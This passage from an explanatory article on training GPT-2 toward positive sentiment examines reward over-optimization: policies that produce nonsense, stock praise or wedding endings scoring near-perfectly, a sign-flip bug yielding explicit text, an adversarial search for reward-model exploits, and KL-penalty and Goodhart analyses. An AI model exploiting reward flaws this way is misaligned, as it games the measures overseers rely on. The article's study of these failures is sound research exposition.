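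SConE's lead over its main rival, best-of-N sampling, is harder to establish. Best-of-N sampling writes several texts and keeps the one with the highest classifier score. The paper's results table gives it an average of 60.7%, barely above ordinary sampling. That is oddly low, because if 57% of texts were positive, keeping the better of just two would produce a positive text about 82% of the time. The paper's discussion of the results also gives best-of-N an average lowest score of 70.8%, while the table has 15.2%. SConE leads on that measure by 14 points if the first figure is right, or by 69 if the second is.

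Zhang and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 that already make its text more positive. They switched off one attention head at a time (a head is a small unit that carries information between positions in the text) and measured how the sentiment of the output changed. They picked the four heads that raised it most and trained a vector of 64 numbers for each, using a DPO-style loss on 1,024 pairs. During generation, they add each vector to its head's output. The method trains 256 numbers in total, compared with the model's 774 million weights.

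With their strength adjusted, the vectors matched the DPO policy's reward at a divergence of about 0.0166 nats per token, 9% less than DPO's 0.0183. Two rival methods that also modify a frozen model's internal states never reached that reward. The advantage over DPO is small, and it comes from comparing a curve for the vectors with a single point for DPO. Another value of β might have given DPO a better point, and another training run might have changed either method's result. The experiment shows more convincingly that so few numbers can have about the same effect as retraining the model.

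The result did not carry over well to a larger model. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the search for useful heads in Qwen2.5-14B, the heads they found changed sentiment less than those chosen by two other methods, and less than one of three random selections.

Success on movie reviews also did not predict success on the harder tasks in the same paper. One of these requires the model to answer questions from a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. When the vectors were active throughout the text, as in the movie-review comparison, Llama-3-8B gave the expected answer and nothing else in 0% of cases, compared with 44% for DPO. Restricting the vectors to the prompt raised their result from 0% to 65%. On Reddit summaries, a somewhat larger intervention came within half a percentage point of DPO with one model and fell almost six points short with another.

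Feng and Pilanci's method, COALA, trains a small network on top of a frozen language model to predict preferences. They wanted a guarantee about training, so they formulated it as a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also a global one. An optimizer therefore can't get stuck as DiscoPOP apparently did on movie reviews. They ran COALA on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory and DPO on a 40 GB data-center card.

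In Feng and Pilanci's survey, people chose COALA's movie reviews 42.7% of the time and DPO's 24.8%, and the other votes went to two other methods. The gap was smaller with automated judges, which compared each method's answers with GPT-4's. After a correction for length, the judges preferred COALA's answers in 27.6% of cases and DPO's in 21.8% when the base model was Llama-3.1-8B. With Mistral-7B the figures were 24.9% and 24.3%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Feng and Pilanci did not report a classifier reward or a KL divergence, so their result can't be added to the DPO paper's plot. They also tested the original 124M GPT-2 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation designed for chat assistants and scored out of 10. That model can't hold a conversation, so the test couldn't separate the training methods, and every version trained on movie reviews got between 1.0 and 1.4.

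Their paper also measures how easy sentiment is. Before the preference stage, COALA's small network learns to sort examples into two classes using only the frozen model's internal representation. With the 124M GPT-2, it was right 79% of the time on movie reviews and 54% on UltraFeedback, a general collection of rated answers, where guessing would give about 50%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 90% and 58%. Zhang and colleagues found something similar inside the larger GPT-2. Of the 160 heads they examined, 52 reliably raised sentiment on average and none reliably lowered it. Of the 128 heads they examined in another model for summaries, three helped and four hurt.

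Both findings fit OpenAI's 2017 discovery that a language model could represent sentiment almost entirely in a single number. A method that doesn't change the weights depends on what the model already represents, and GPT-2 represents sentiment unusually well. Movie reviews are therefore close to the most favorable test for such a method, and good results on them are little evidence of how it would handle preferences that are harder to read from the model's internal states. All three papers also included other tasks. For example, Ahmed and colleagues controlled the toxicity and topic of text from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and SConE outperformed the other methods there too.

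### What students build and observe

In courses, the task's main attraction is that a student can write the essential parts by hand. In *Homework 2*, students fine-tune the tutorial's GPT-2 with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. For each continuation $y$ of a prompt $x$, it changes the weights θ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where α is the learning rate and R is the classifier's probability that the text is positive. The starter code loads the models, generates text and looks up the probability of each token. Students must turn the classifier's output into a reward, add up the log probabilities of the tokens and write the loss. They also have to notice that standard optimizers minimize, so the loss needs a minus sign. Without it, the training would aim for low rewards.

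The plan is to use half of the 25,000 training reviews in batches of four, which makes 3,125 updates and fits on a free online GPU. The program prints the current texts every ten steps. Afterwards, students plot the loss and the average reward and answer questions about the curves. Beginners may be surprised that the two curves need not move in opposite directions. The loss for a text is −R log π(y|x), so a higher reward R makes the loss larger.

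REINFORCE in this form also shows why PPO has a value function. Since R is a probability, it is never negative, so every update pushes up the probability of whatever the policy wrote. If four texts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, all four are pushed up, and the policy improves only because some are pushed harder. Subtracting the average of 0.55 first would give +0.35, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.35, making the two poor texts less likely. The assignment mentions such a baseline as an option. Its starter code has no reference model or KL penalty, so students can discover drift only by reading the printed texts. In a separate exercise, they examine a public set of human preference data from Anthropic.

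The curriculum of ARENA, a program that trains people for technical work in AI safety, starts with an even simpler reward. In arena-in-12-weeks' *PPO and RLHF*, an unofficial study plan for the material, learners first use PPO to balance a pole on a moving cart. They then apply the same update to a language model, with the text so far in place of the cart's position and the next token in place of a push to the left or right. The language model's first reward is the number of periods in the text, which anyone can count without a classifier. ARENA's notebook continues with a sentiment reward, but the study plan stops before it. Learners can optionally train on the period reward with and without the KL penalty, keeping the starting model, prompts, random seed and sampling settings fixed so that any difference comes from the penalty.

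Such a course can be taught without language models. A Stanford assignment teaches both reinforcement learning from human preferences and DPO on a simulated robot. Courses that do use language models increasingly cover rewards that a program can check, usually together with GRPO. The ARENA notebook ends with GRPO, and Calvin University's *Training from Rollouts* (2026) covers both human feedback and verified rewards, and warns that people may prefer a confident wrong answer to a messy correct one. TRL has also moved toward rewards that a program can check.

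## What do the outputs look like when the reward is pushed too far?

When training pushes the sentiment score too far, the policy may write nonsense, or good English that always ends up saying much the same thing. The clearest example of nonsense comes from the 2019 experiment with book passages, in which Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy on the Amazon classifier's log odds with no KL penalty and printed what it wrote.

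### Nonsense with a near-perfect score

The policy wrote two continuations for each of three unrelated excerpts. In the first, a woman thinks fondly of a man. In the second, a character called Palmer rolls her eyes at someone, and in the third, somebody wonders whether a man was really aboard an aircraft that exploded. All six continuations were the same: an exclamation mark followed by "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

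Before reward training, the model continued the same excerpts sensibly. The woman "had been unable to give it back", and the other character had come in a corset. After training, the excerpt had no visible effect on the output. The policy therefore shows mode collapse, meaning that it gives nearly the same output to every prompt, and it no longer writes grammatically. Its outputs scored about +8.0 on average, which corresponds to a 99.97% chance of being positive.

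The paper doesn't explain why these words score so well. The classifier was trained only on product reviews, and "easily" and "instantly" would fit in a favorable one, so the string may be a list of words that usually accompany praise. Amazon reviewers rarely write strings like this, so training would not have taught the classifier to give them low scores.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to restore variety with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over many continuations. They set a target of 30 nats. If that applies to a whole 24-token continuation, it is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 10 trillion continuations, or among three or four tokens at each position. The outputs then differed from one another but were still gibberish. All six contain "Love this ride instantly", most contain the name Liam, and several contain "prisingly", apparently the end of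 "surprisingly".

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for having many possible outputs, whether they are 10 trillion sentences or 10 trillion strings of nonsense. The KL penalty also discourages the policy from becoming too predictable, but it penalizes text that the reference model would be unlikely to write. With the bonus, the average score was again about +8.0, so the added variety barely reduced the reward. Evidently, many nonsense strings score highly, and the policy without the bonus had not just found a rare exception.

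### Every story becomes a wedding

In a second, stranger case, the text made sense. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a policy that OpenAI accidentally trained too far against a positive-sentiment reward model. Whatever the prompt, the policy's continuation ended up describing a wedding party. The story usually led to the party in a plausible way, but at least once the policy inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about one.

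The post's author heard this account from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers on the 2019 paper, and introduces it as "something like this". The post refers only to "a GPT policy", so the model may not have been GPT-2, and it doesn't include samples, the KL coefficient or the number of prompts. Christiano said the prompts all came from a fiction dataset. Fiction and positive sentiment both match the 2019 project, but it is a guess that the account describes that project.

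A reply under the post suggests that the reward model was a weak predictor of sentiment and was probably much more confident that weddings are positive than that other happy events are. A wedding would then be the highest-scoring ending for any story. A model rewarded for answering requests would behave differently, because the best answer depends on the request. It might settle on one stock answer for each kind of question. The explanation is plausible, and anyone who still has the reward model could test it by scoring stories that end in weddings, births, reunions and victories.

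The post calls the wedding party an attractor, meaning a state the text keeps returning to even after someone changes the preceding words. It suggests that a policy first acquires several attractors, which merge into one as training continues. It also predicts that the policy would use section breaks more often when a prompt offers no short, believable way to bring in a wedding. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never investigated the behavior further, so both ideas remain untested on that policy.

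The many smiles in the 2019 samples may be a mild form of the same thing, because a smile, like a wedding, fits into almost any scene. But the policy that produced them was trained with a KL penalty, and its stories still differed in other ways.

### A reversed goal in good English

In the third case, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug while reorganizing their code. It reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty in a run that used human labels. The resulting policy wrote the worst text it could by the labelers' standard, but the text was still fluent.

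Two reversals sound worse than one, but here the second repaired part of the damage done by the first. The paper defines the full reward for a continuation as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If a program maximizes −R instead of R, the objective becomes

$$-r(x,y) + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The policy then earns reward for negative text and also for moving away from the reference model, which leads to gibberish. This would explain why the paper says that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text. Now suppose that the bug also turns the minus sign inside R into a plus. The program then maximizes

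$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The penalty works normally again, and only the sentiment goal is reversed. The paper doesn't give these formulas, but this reading fits its description of the bug. If the bug had reversed only r, the penalty would have kept the text coherent without a second error.

The labelers' instructions ruled out sexually explicit text, so the reward model had learned to give it very low scores, which the bug turned into very high ones. The policy quickly learned to write nothing but sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocuous. If the reward had come from the Amazon classifier, the same bug would more likely have produced complaints, because that classifier had learned only to tell bad product reviews from good ones.

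The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem when it had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker stop the production line, so that any labeler could halt a training run that was going wrong. A person reading a few samples would have noticed the problem at once. An automatic fluency check would probably not have helped, because the penalty was keeping the text fluent.

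### Movie reviews with a weaker and weaker penalty

The evidence for these three cases is a handful of samples and two anecdotes. Ramamurthy and colleagues measured the effect of the penalty more systematically, on movie reviews. They used PPO to train the 124M GPT-2 to continue review openings of up to 64 tokens with 48 more. They ran the training five times with each of three KL targets (0.02, 0.05 and 0.1) and five times with no penalty. Their formula computes the divergence per token, so over 48 tokens the targets come to roughly 1, 2.4 and 4.8 nats, all below the tutorial's target of 6.

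| KL target per token | Sentiment | Perplexity | Word variety within a passage | Distinct word pairs | Entropy of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.682 | 0.294 | 13.72 |
| 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 0.680 | 0.297 | 13.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 0.671 | 0.286 | 13.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.664 | 0.278 | 13.37 |
| No penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.577 | 0.197 | 11.87 |

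Sentiment is the classifier's average score, from 0 to 1. The two columns after perplexity measure repetition. Word variety is the number of different words in a stretch of text divided by its length, averaged over many stretches. Distinct word pairs is the number of different pairs of adjacent words in all the output, divided by the total number of pairs. The last column measures how evenly the output uses those pairs, apparently in bits.

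With a penalty, the policy became somewhat more positive and hardly changed otherwise. The difference in sentiment between the targets of 0.05 and 0.1 was smaller than the variation between runs. Without the penalty, sentiment rose three times as much as it did with the loosest target, but perplexity rose by 30% and the number of distinct word pairs fell by a third. Their entropy fell from the equivalent of about 13,500 equally common pairs before training to about 3,700 after it.

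Some of the runs without a penalty must also have lost far more variety than others, because the standard deviation of the distinct-pair figure was 0.036, compared with 0.009 or less with a penalty. These changes took little training. Each run lasted 64,000 steps, which is about 1,300 continuations if a step is one token, as in the paper's definition of the task. The tutorial used about 15 times as many.

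According to Ramamurthy and colleagues, the policy trained without a penalty learned to produce positive phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" and "worth watching", regardless of context. One of their prompts is a thoughtful review of Ingmar Bergman's *Shame*, a bleak film about war. The policy finished the sentence, gave the film 4 out of 5, and then wrote "I highly recommend these movies!" three times between further ratings. Another prompt describes a thriller in which a woman vanishes and her sister searches for her. The policy mentioned the police and then switched to "A Very Merry Christmas", which it called "a wonderful family movie". This switch, like the section break before the wedding party, replaced an unpromising story with a more positive one.

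The penalty did not completely prevent stock phrases. One policy was trained with a penalty using NLPO, the PPO variant that permits only the more likely tokens. Given a prompt that praised Al Pacino's acting, it wrote "Highly recommend. Highly recommend!" and called the film a must-see. Without a penalty, NLPO gave no protection. Its sentiment was 0.858, its perplexity 41.4 and its share of distinct word pairs 0.201, all nearly the same as PPO's. NLPO uses a recent copy of the policy to determine which tokens are likely, so as the policy drifts toward stock praise, the permitted tokens do too.

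Ramamurthy and colleagues also had people rate 100 continuations from each model, with three raters for each text.

| Source of the text | Coherence | Positivity |
|---|---|---|
| The original human review | 4.13 | 3.01 |
| GPT-2 before training | 3.60 | 3.10 |
| PPO with a penalty | 3.46 | 3.58 |
| PPO without a penalty | 3.16 | 4.36 |

Both the raters and the classifier scored the reviews as more positive when the penalty was removed. The raters also scored them 0.30 lower on coherence, which is less than half the gap between the penalized policy and the human reviewers. This is a much milder failure than the nonsense of 2019. The individual ratings were noisy, since agreement between raters was only 0.12 to 0.20 for the two PPO policies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters judged each text separately, so their scores don't measure how often the policy gave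 the same recommendation to different films.

The true KL divergences may not match the targets. The program sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens and enforced a minimum length of 48 tokens, and both settings can distort the KL estimate.

A technique from 2023 lets the policy drift from the starting model but regularly resets it to a running average of its own weights, then resets that average to the starting model. On a movie-review task, this gave higher reward with less drift than the methods it was compared against.

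### Which measurements give a warning

Some of these failures are easier to detect from numbers than others. In the table below, only the row on stock praise is based on published measurements, and the other rows are inferred from the samples and descriptions.

| Failure | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Variety of word pairs | Reading a single text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same nonsense for every prompt | No warning | Warning | Warning | Warning |
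| Varied nonsense, with an entropy bonus | No warning | Warning | Weak warning | Warning |
| Stock praise | No warning | Weak warning | Warning | Weak warning |
| A wedding in every story | No warning | Probably none | Probably weak | No warning |
| Reversed signs | Warning, if recorded before the reversal | No warning | Uncertain | Warning |

Perplexity is the measure that papers on this task most often report alongside reward, but it has a serious gap because it doesn't detect repetition across reviews. *RRHF* (2023) samples several responses, ranks them by reward and trains the model to give the better ones higher probability. On movie reviews, without a KL penalty, this method reached a sentiment score of 0.990 with a perplexity of 32.1. PPO without a penalty, from the same starting model, reached 0.796 with a perplexity of 42.9. RRHF's result is almost perfect by these two measures,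 but a policy that ended every review with the same common sentence of praise could get similar figures. *RRHF* uses only these measures to judge the outcome, and they can't distinguish this kind of collapse from a real success.

With a penalty of 0.1, RRHF's lead over PPO nearly disappeared, with scores of 0.635 and 0.626. So most of its apparent advantage came from the condition where collapse is most likely, which is also where a count of distinct word pairs would have been most useful.

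The PPO figures in that comparison are identical to those of Ramamurthy and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues' paper on Cal-DPO also lists the same reward and perplexity, both for PPO and for the model before preference training, presumably taken from the earlier work. If so, its rewards are average scores between 0 and 1, not log odds, and its comparison reuses an earlier PPO run that was held to a strict KL target.

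High perplexity can also have more than one cause. In another experiment, Ramamurthy and colleagues varied the discount factor, which reduces the influence of the final score on earlier tokens. At 0.95, the score counts for only about 9% as much at the first of 48 tokens as at the last. At 1, it counts equally everywhere. With the factor at 1 and the penalty in place, PPO's perplexity rose to 41.0, almost as high as without a penalty. Yet its share of distinct word pairs was 0.295, the same as before training, and its sentiment was only 0.651. The text had become less natural without becoming repetitive or much more positive. A researcher who looked only at perplexity would have confused this with the collapse into stock praise. (A factor of 1 isn't always harmful. Ziegler and colleagues used it in 2019 and got fluent stories.)

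KL divergence rises both when the policy writes unlikely text, such as nonsense, and when it concentrates on a few outputs. It can't show which has happened, or whether the change is bad, since a policy that writes only good positive reviews has also moved away from the reference model. *PITA* (2025), a method that steers a frozen model as it generates text, measures KL divergence per token and the average positive logit on 5,000 review openings. It reports that the tutorial's classifier typically gives logits between −3 and +3. Plain praise such as "this movie was really good!!" already scores near the top of that range, so a policy has little room to score higher with ordinary writing. Nonsense could still score outside the range, which describes only typical text.

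An average can also hide empty outputs. A classifier that reads the prompt as well as the continuation can give a high score even when the continuation is blank. When Zhang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B toward positive sentiment by altering its internal states, they tested ten strengths on 2,048 prompts and counted empty outputs separately. One method of choosing where to intervene left up to 3.6% of outputs empty, or about 74 prompts, while the others left none. The model had not gone through reward training, but the same count would be useful in any version of the task where the policy can stop early.

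The wedding parties are the hardest failure to detect with automatic measures, because a story that leads to a wedding can still use a wide vocabulary, and each next word may be nearly as unpredictable as in ordinary fiction. A reader who sees only one such story has no reason to be suspicious. The simplest check is to read continuations of several unrelated prompts side by side, then search all the output for whatever recurs.

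*Mysteries of mode collapse* describes a test in which the author edited an answer from text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, and let the model continue. Asked "Are bugs real?", the model had concluded that individuals must decide for themselves. The author replaced the second sentence of the answer with a claim about people who "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", and the model still ended with the same sentence as before, word for word. Sampling at higher temperatures did not bring back the missing variety either. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon became incoherent. The author had believed that OpenAI trained this model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but later corrected the post because OpenAI had used a different method. The test works regardless of how a model was trained, and with GPT-2 it would take only a few lines of code.

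## Why does training find such outputs, and what does the KL penalty do?

Degenerate outputs have two causes. The sentiment classifier gives very high scores to some strings that no reviewer would write, and a policy trained on the score alone gets the highest reward by writing only its highest-scoring text. A better classifier would stop the nonsense but not the repetition. The KL penalty counters both because it lowers the reward for text that the reference model would rarely write. How well it works depends on the KL coefficient β, the form of the reward and the length of the run.

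### How nonsense gets a high score

Training on real reviews constrains a sentiment classifier's scores for text that resembles reviews, but leaves its scores for other text largely arbitrary. The classifier still returns a score for any input, including "easily easily easily".

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) tested this in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* with RoBERTa, the type of model behind the SiEBERT classifier. They trained it to classify the sentiment of sentences from movie reviews, then ruined the test sentences in several ways. One way was to replace the less important half of each sentence's tokens with one of the most important ones, which produces text similar to the gibberish of 2019. Human judges found every sample of this kind meaningless, but the classifier still gave 81% of the strings the same label as the original sentences, compared with 50% for guessing. Its average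 confidence was 99.1% across all kinds of ruined text and 99.8% on intact sentences.

The likely reason is that these classifiers rely on keywords. When Pham, Bui and colleagues shuffled the words of test sentences in several language tasks (*Out of Order*, 2020), 75% to 90% of BERT-based classifiers' correct predictions stayed the same.

These experiments show that nonsense can score as well as real text. Training will prefer nonsense only if some of it scores better than real text. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^113 strings of 24 tokens. If about 30 tokens are plausible at each position, as the perplexities in the movie-review experiments suggest, only about one string in 10^77 is plausible English. Because nonsense strings so greatly outnumber plausible ones, the highest-scoring string is probably nonsense, even if typical nonsense gets an unremarkable score.

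Some scoring models are harder to fool, or at least the text that fools them is harder to find. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used an automated attack to search for strings that a 7-billion-parameter reward model for chat assistants would score highly. Their best string scored only two or three points above ordinary text. They could not search every string, so higher-scoring ones may exist.

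Gupta and colleagues also found that classifiers trained to recognize invalid text could reject it without becoming less accurate on real sentences. In the sentiment task, this would remove the kinds of nonsense included in the classifier's training examples, but reward training would still favor any kind the classifier missed.

### Why the best policy repeats itself

Without the KL penalty, training maximizes only the policy's average reward, and any probability the policy gives to a text below the top score lowers that average. The best policy therefore writes only top-scoring texts. If several texts tie, it can divide its probability among them in any proportion. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states this as a theorem and calls the result preference collapse, because the policy ignores what a minority of people prefer.

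Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this does not come from errors in the reward or a poor search for good texts. If a perfect judge of movie reviews scored one sentence 2.50 and another 2.49, the policy with the highest expected reward would never write the second.

Losing all the other texts can matter even if the one that remains really is the best. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarization people may want only the single best output for each input, but they reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain a model is, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor. For movie reviews, nobody wants a thousand identical texts, but a score that rates one text at a time can't penalize repetition across them.

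Under this argument, the policy should produce one output for each prompt, but the outputs could still differ between prompts. The argument therefore doesn't explain why the 2019 policy wrote the same string after three unrelated excerpts. Perhaps the same words raised the classifier's score in any context, or perhaps training found a string that worked everywhere, and adapting it to each prompt would have added little reward.

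### An example with three continuations

With the KL penalty, the optimal policy balances each text's reward against its probability under the reference model. The formula multiplies that probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a prompt has only three possible continuations, with rewards measured in log odds: a neutral one with probability 0.6 and reward 0, a positive one with probability 0.399 and reward 2.5, and a piece of gibberish with probability 0.001 and reward 8.

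| Policy | Neutral | Positive | Gibberish | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 1.01 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 2 | 29.3% | 68.0% | 2.7% | 1.91 | 0.24 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 7.1% | 57.6% | 35.3% | 4.26 | 2.13 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.007% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 7.96 | 6.83 |
| Optimum, no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8.00 | 6.91 |

With β at 2, the penalty works as intended, and most of the output is the positive continuation. Lowering β to 0.5 replaces almost all of it with gibberish. The average reward rises steadily down the table, but the share of good text rises and then falls, so a researcher watching only the reward would miss the decline.

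A probability of one in a thousand is far too generous for gibberish. Ten tokens picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary, each as likely as any other, would have a probability of about $e^{-108}$, so $e^{-100}$ is a reasonable figure for a short nonsense string. The gibberish and the positive continuation are equally likely at the optimum when the gain in reward equals β times the difference in log probability:

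$$\beta = \frac{8 - 2.5}{\log 0.399 + 100} \approx 0.0555.$$

The change around this value is abrupt. At β = 0.06 the optimal policy writes about one gibberish continuation for every 1,700 positive ones, and at β = 0.05 it writes about 55,000 gibberish continuations for every positive one. At 0.2, the tutorial's starting value, gibberish is unlikely enough to ignore. Even if 10 trillion gibberish strings shared the top score, their combined probability would be about $e^{-70}$, and the threshold would rise only to 0.08.

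A fourth continuation makes the example more realistic. Suppose that a piece of stock praise has a probability of $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000, and a reward of 6. As β falls, stock praise overtakes the ordinary positive review at about 0.39, and gibberish overtakes stock praise only at about 0.022. The optimal policy therefore favors fluent clichés over a wide range of β before it favors nonsense. The numbers are invented, but the order fits the observed outputs. Stock praise is much less unusual than gibberish, so it needs a smaller reward advantage to become common.

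### Why an entropy bonus does not bring back English

The KL penalty contains an entropy bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the identity that separates the two:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)].$$

A plain entropy bonus rewards only the entropy $H(\pi)$. It leaves out the KL penalty's other term, the expected log-probability of the policy's texts under the reference model, which is the only part of the objective that favors English.

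With the entropy bonus alone, the optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, as if the reference model had given every string the same probability. In the three-continuation example, the policy would write gibberish 92% of the time with β at 2. Raising β to 8 reduces this to 53%, but no value brings it below a third, because even a policy that chose at random would pick gibberish that often. The problem is much worse with real text, since nearly all strings are nonsense. A small bonus produces high-scoring nonsense, a very large one produces random tokens, and no value in between produces English. The 2019 run with an entropy bonus produced varied gibberish, as the formula predicts.

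### What changes when the reward has a ceiling

Log odds have no upper limit, but a reward expressed as a probability cannot exceed 1. In the example, log odds of 0, 2.5 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 0.5, 0.924 and 0.9997. Switching the reward from log odds to probability therefore cuts the gibberish's lead over the positive continuation from 5.5 to 0.076.

Probabilities span a smaller range than log odds, so a fair comparison also needs a smaller β. With β at 0.17, a probability reward favors the positive continuation over the neutral one by a factor of about 12, the same as log odds with β at 1. The optimal policy then writes gibberish 0.35% of the time, compared with 35% for log odds, because the ceiling on probability leaves little incentive to push the score beyond that of positive text.

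The KL penalty also limits how far the optimal policy can drift from the reference model. The optimal policy must do at least as well as the reference model on the full objective, so β times its divergence can't be larger than the reward it gains. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most 1/β. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) also gives this bound. With β at 0.2, the limit is 5 nats. A policy that always wrote a string with a reference probability of $e^{-100}$ would have a divergence of 100 nats, so it can't be the optimum unless β is 0.01 or less. A controller with a target of 6 nats would have to lower β from 0.2 to reach it.

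Unbounded quantities cause a similar problem in preference training. According to *Alignment For Performance Improvement in Conversation Bots* (2024), DPO is prone to overfitting partly because its objective applies an unbounded function to the probability that people prefer one answer to another. An alternative called identity preference optimization uses the probability itself, so no comparison can count for more than 1.

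A ceiling on the reward doesn't correct the classifier, which still scores the gibberish slightly higher. Without a KL penalty, the best policy under either reward would write only gibberish, although a lead of 0.076 would push a real training run toward it much less strongly.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for the optimum as Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in light of evidence. The reference model is the prior, a belief about which texts are plausible before considering sentiment. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. PPO with a KL penalty is then a form of variational inference, a standard technique that adjusts a manageable distribution to approximate a posterior that can't be computed directly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for AI agents and notes that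 the equivalence was already known in control theory.

In the Bayesian reading, the KL penalty turns the search for maximum reward into an update of the reference model, which explains where the penalty comes from. It would look arbitrary if it were only a safeguard added to reinforcement learning, since many other measures of drift would also hold the policy back.

The sentiment task fits the Bayesian reading unusually well, because a classifier's probability is a measure of evidence. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability and β is 1, the optimum is SConE's target, GPT-2's distribution over reviews given that the review is positive. In the three-continuation example, this reward raises the share of gibberish only from 0.1% to 0.15%, while using log odds as the reward at the same β raises it to 35%. The classifier's near-certainty that the gibberish is positive can at most double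 its weight relative to a text with an even chance under log probability, but multiplies that weight by almost 3,000 under log odds. Lowering β also exaggerates the evidence. A β of 0.5 squares the classifier's probability, as if two independent classifiers had read the text and agreed.

Korbak and colleagues therefore separate the choice of what distribution the model should have from the choice of how to approximate it, whether by training or by filtering the reference model's output. A bad result can come from the wrong target or from a poor approximation of the right one. With log odds as the reward and a small β, the target is wrong, so better optimization makes the result worse. A target that simply excluded every text not rated clearly positive would leave gibberish at 0.25% in the example, however high its score.

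Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that it leads to collapse without the divergence term, while methods that minimize a divergence without being equivalent to reinforcement learning work about as well as the usual recipe. They conclude that the divergence must account for the success. This gives too little credit to the reward, which determines the target, since a KL penalty toward a bad target does not help. They acknowledge that a policy can exploit weaknesses in learned reward models, and that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

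They also mention that in an earlier study of chat assistants, the average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, which they can't explain. The formula for the optimal policy predicts this relationship in the simple case where the rewards of the reference model's texts follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is σ, the optimal policy gains σ²/β in reward at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. At 8 nats, that would be four standard deviations.

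### When rare texts have enormous rewards

The KL penalty limits how often the policy can write an unusual text, but the damage also depends on how large that text's reward is. Kwa and colleagues split the reward into true quality plus an error and ask whether a small KL divergence guarantees good quality. The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

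Suppose the probability that the reference model writes a text with a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$, which is a heavy tail. Texts with rewards above 10,000 then make up one output in 100 million. A policy that writes them once in every thousand outputs gains at least 10 in average reward, and its divergence from the reference model is only about 0.01 nats. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, a light tail, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy tail, some policies reach arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence. If true quality has a light tail, those policies are no better than the reference model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The problem isn't limited to KL divergence, since selecting outputs above a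 very high score has a similar result.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence would more likely grow together. They are more worried about runs that hold the divergence at a fixed value, as OpenAI's controller did in 2019. Once the reward is large, such a policy can increase it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and training does little to keep the rest of its text good. A toy model leads them to think this outcome is likely, but they don't prove it.

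Their measurements of real reward models are mostly reassuring. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 16,000 texts by a chat model, and the scores were approximately normal, so their distribution had a light tail. Scores for random tokens were also roughly normal with a smaller reward model, but the evidence was ambiguous with the larger one. The high-scoring strings from their automated attack were so improbable that using the best one in 1% of outputs would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

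The movie-review task is safer still. A reward that is a probability can't exceed 1, so it has no heavy tail. Log odds have no fixed ceiling, but shifting the policy to an output that scores 8 and has probability $e^{-100}$ under the original model would raise the reward by only 5.5 while adding about 100 nats of KL divergence. If the true goal is defined as the classifier's score, the reward has no error and the theorem doesn't apply. It becomes relevant only when people judge the reviews by their own standards. Kwa and colleagues name bounded rewards as a way to prevent the problem. A bound does little harm in the sentiment task, but bounds can be harmful in some other settings. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a huge one.

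Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee that quality improves either. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality keeps improving as the KL penalty weakens if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and if quality has no upper limit. The gibberish of 2019 violates the independence assumption because the classifier made its largest errors on the worst text. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

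### When the target itself lacks variety

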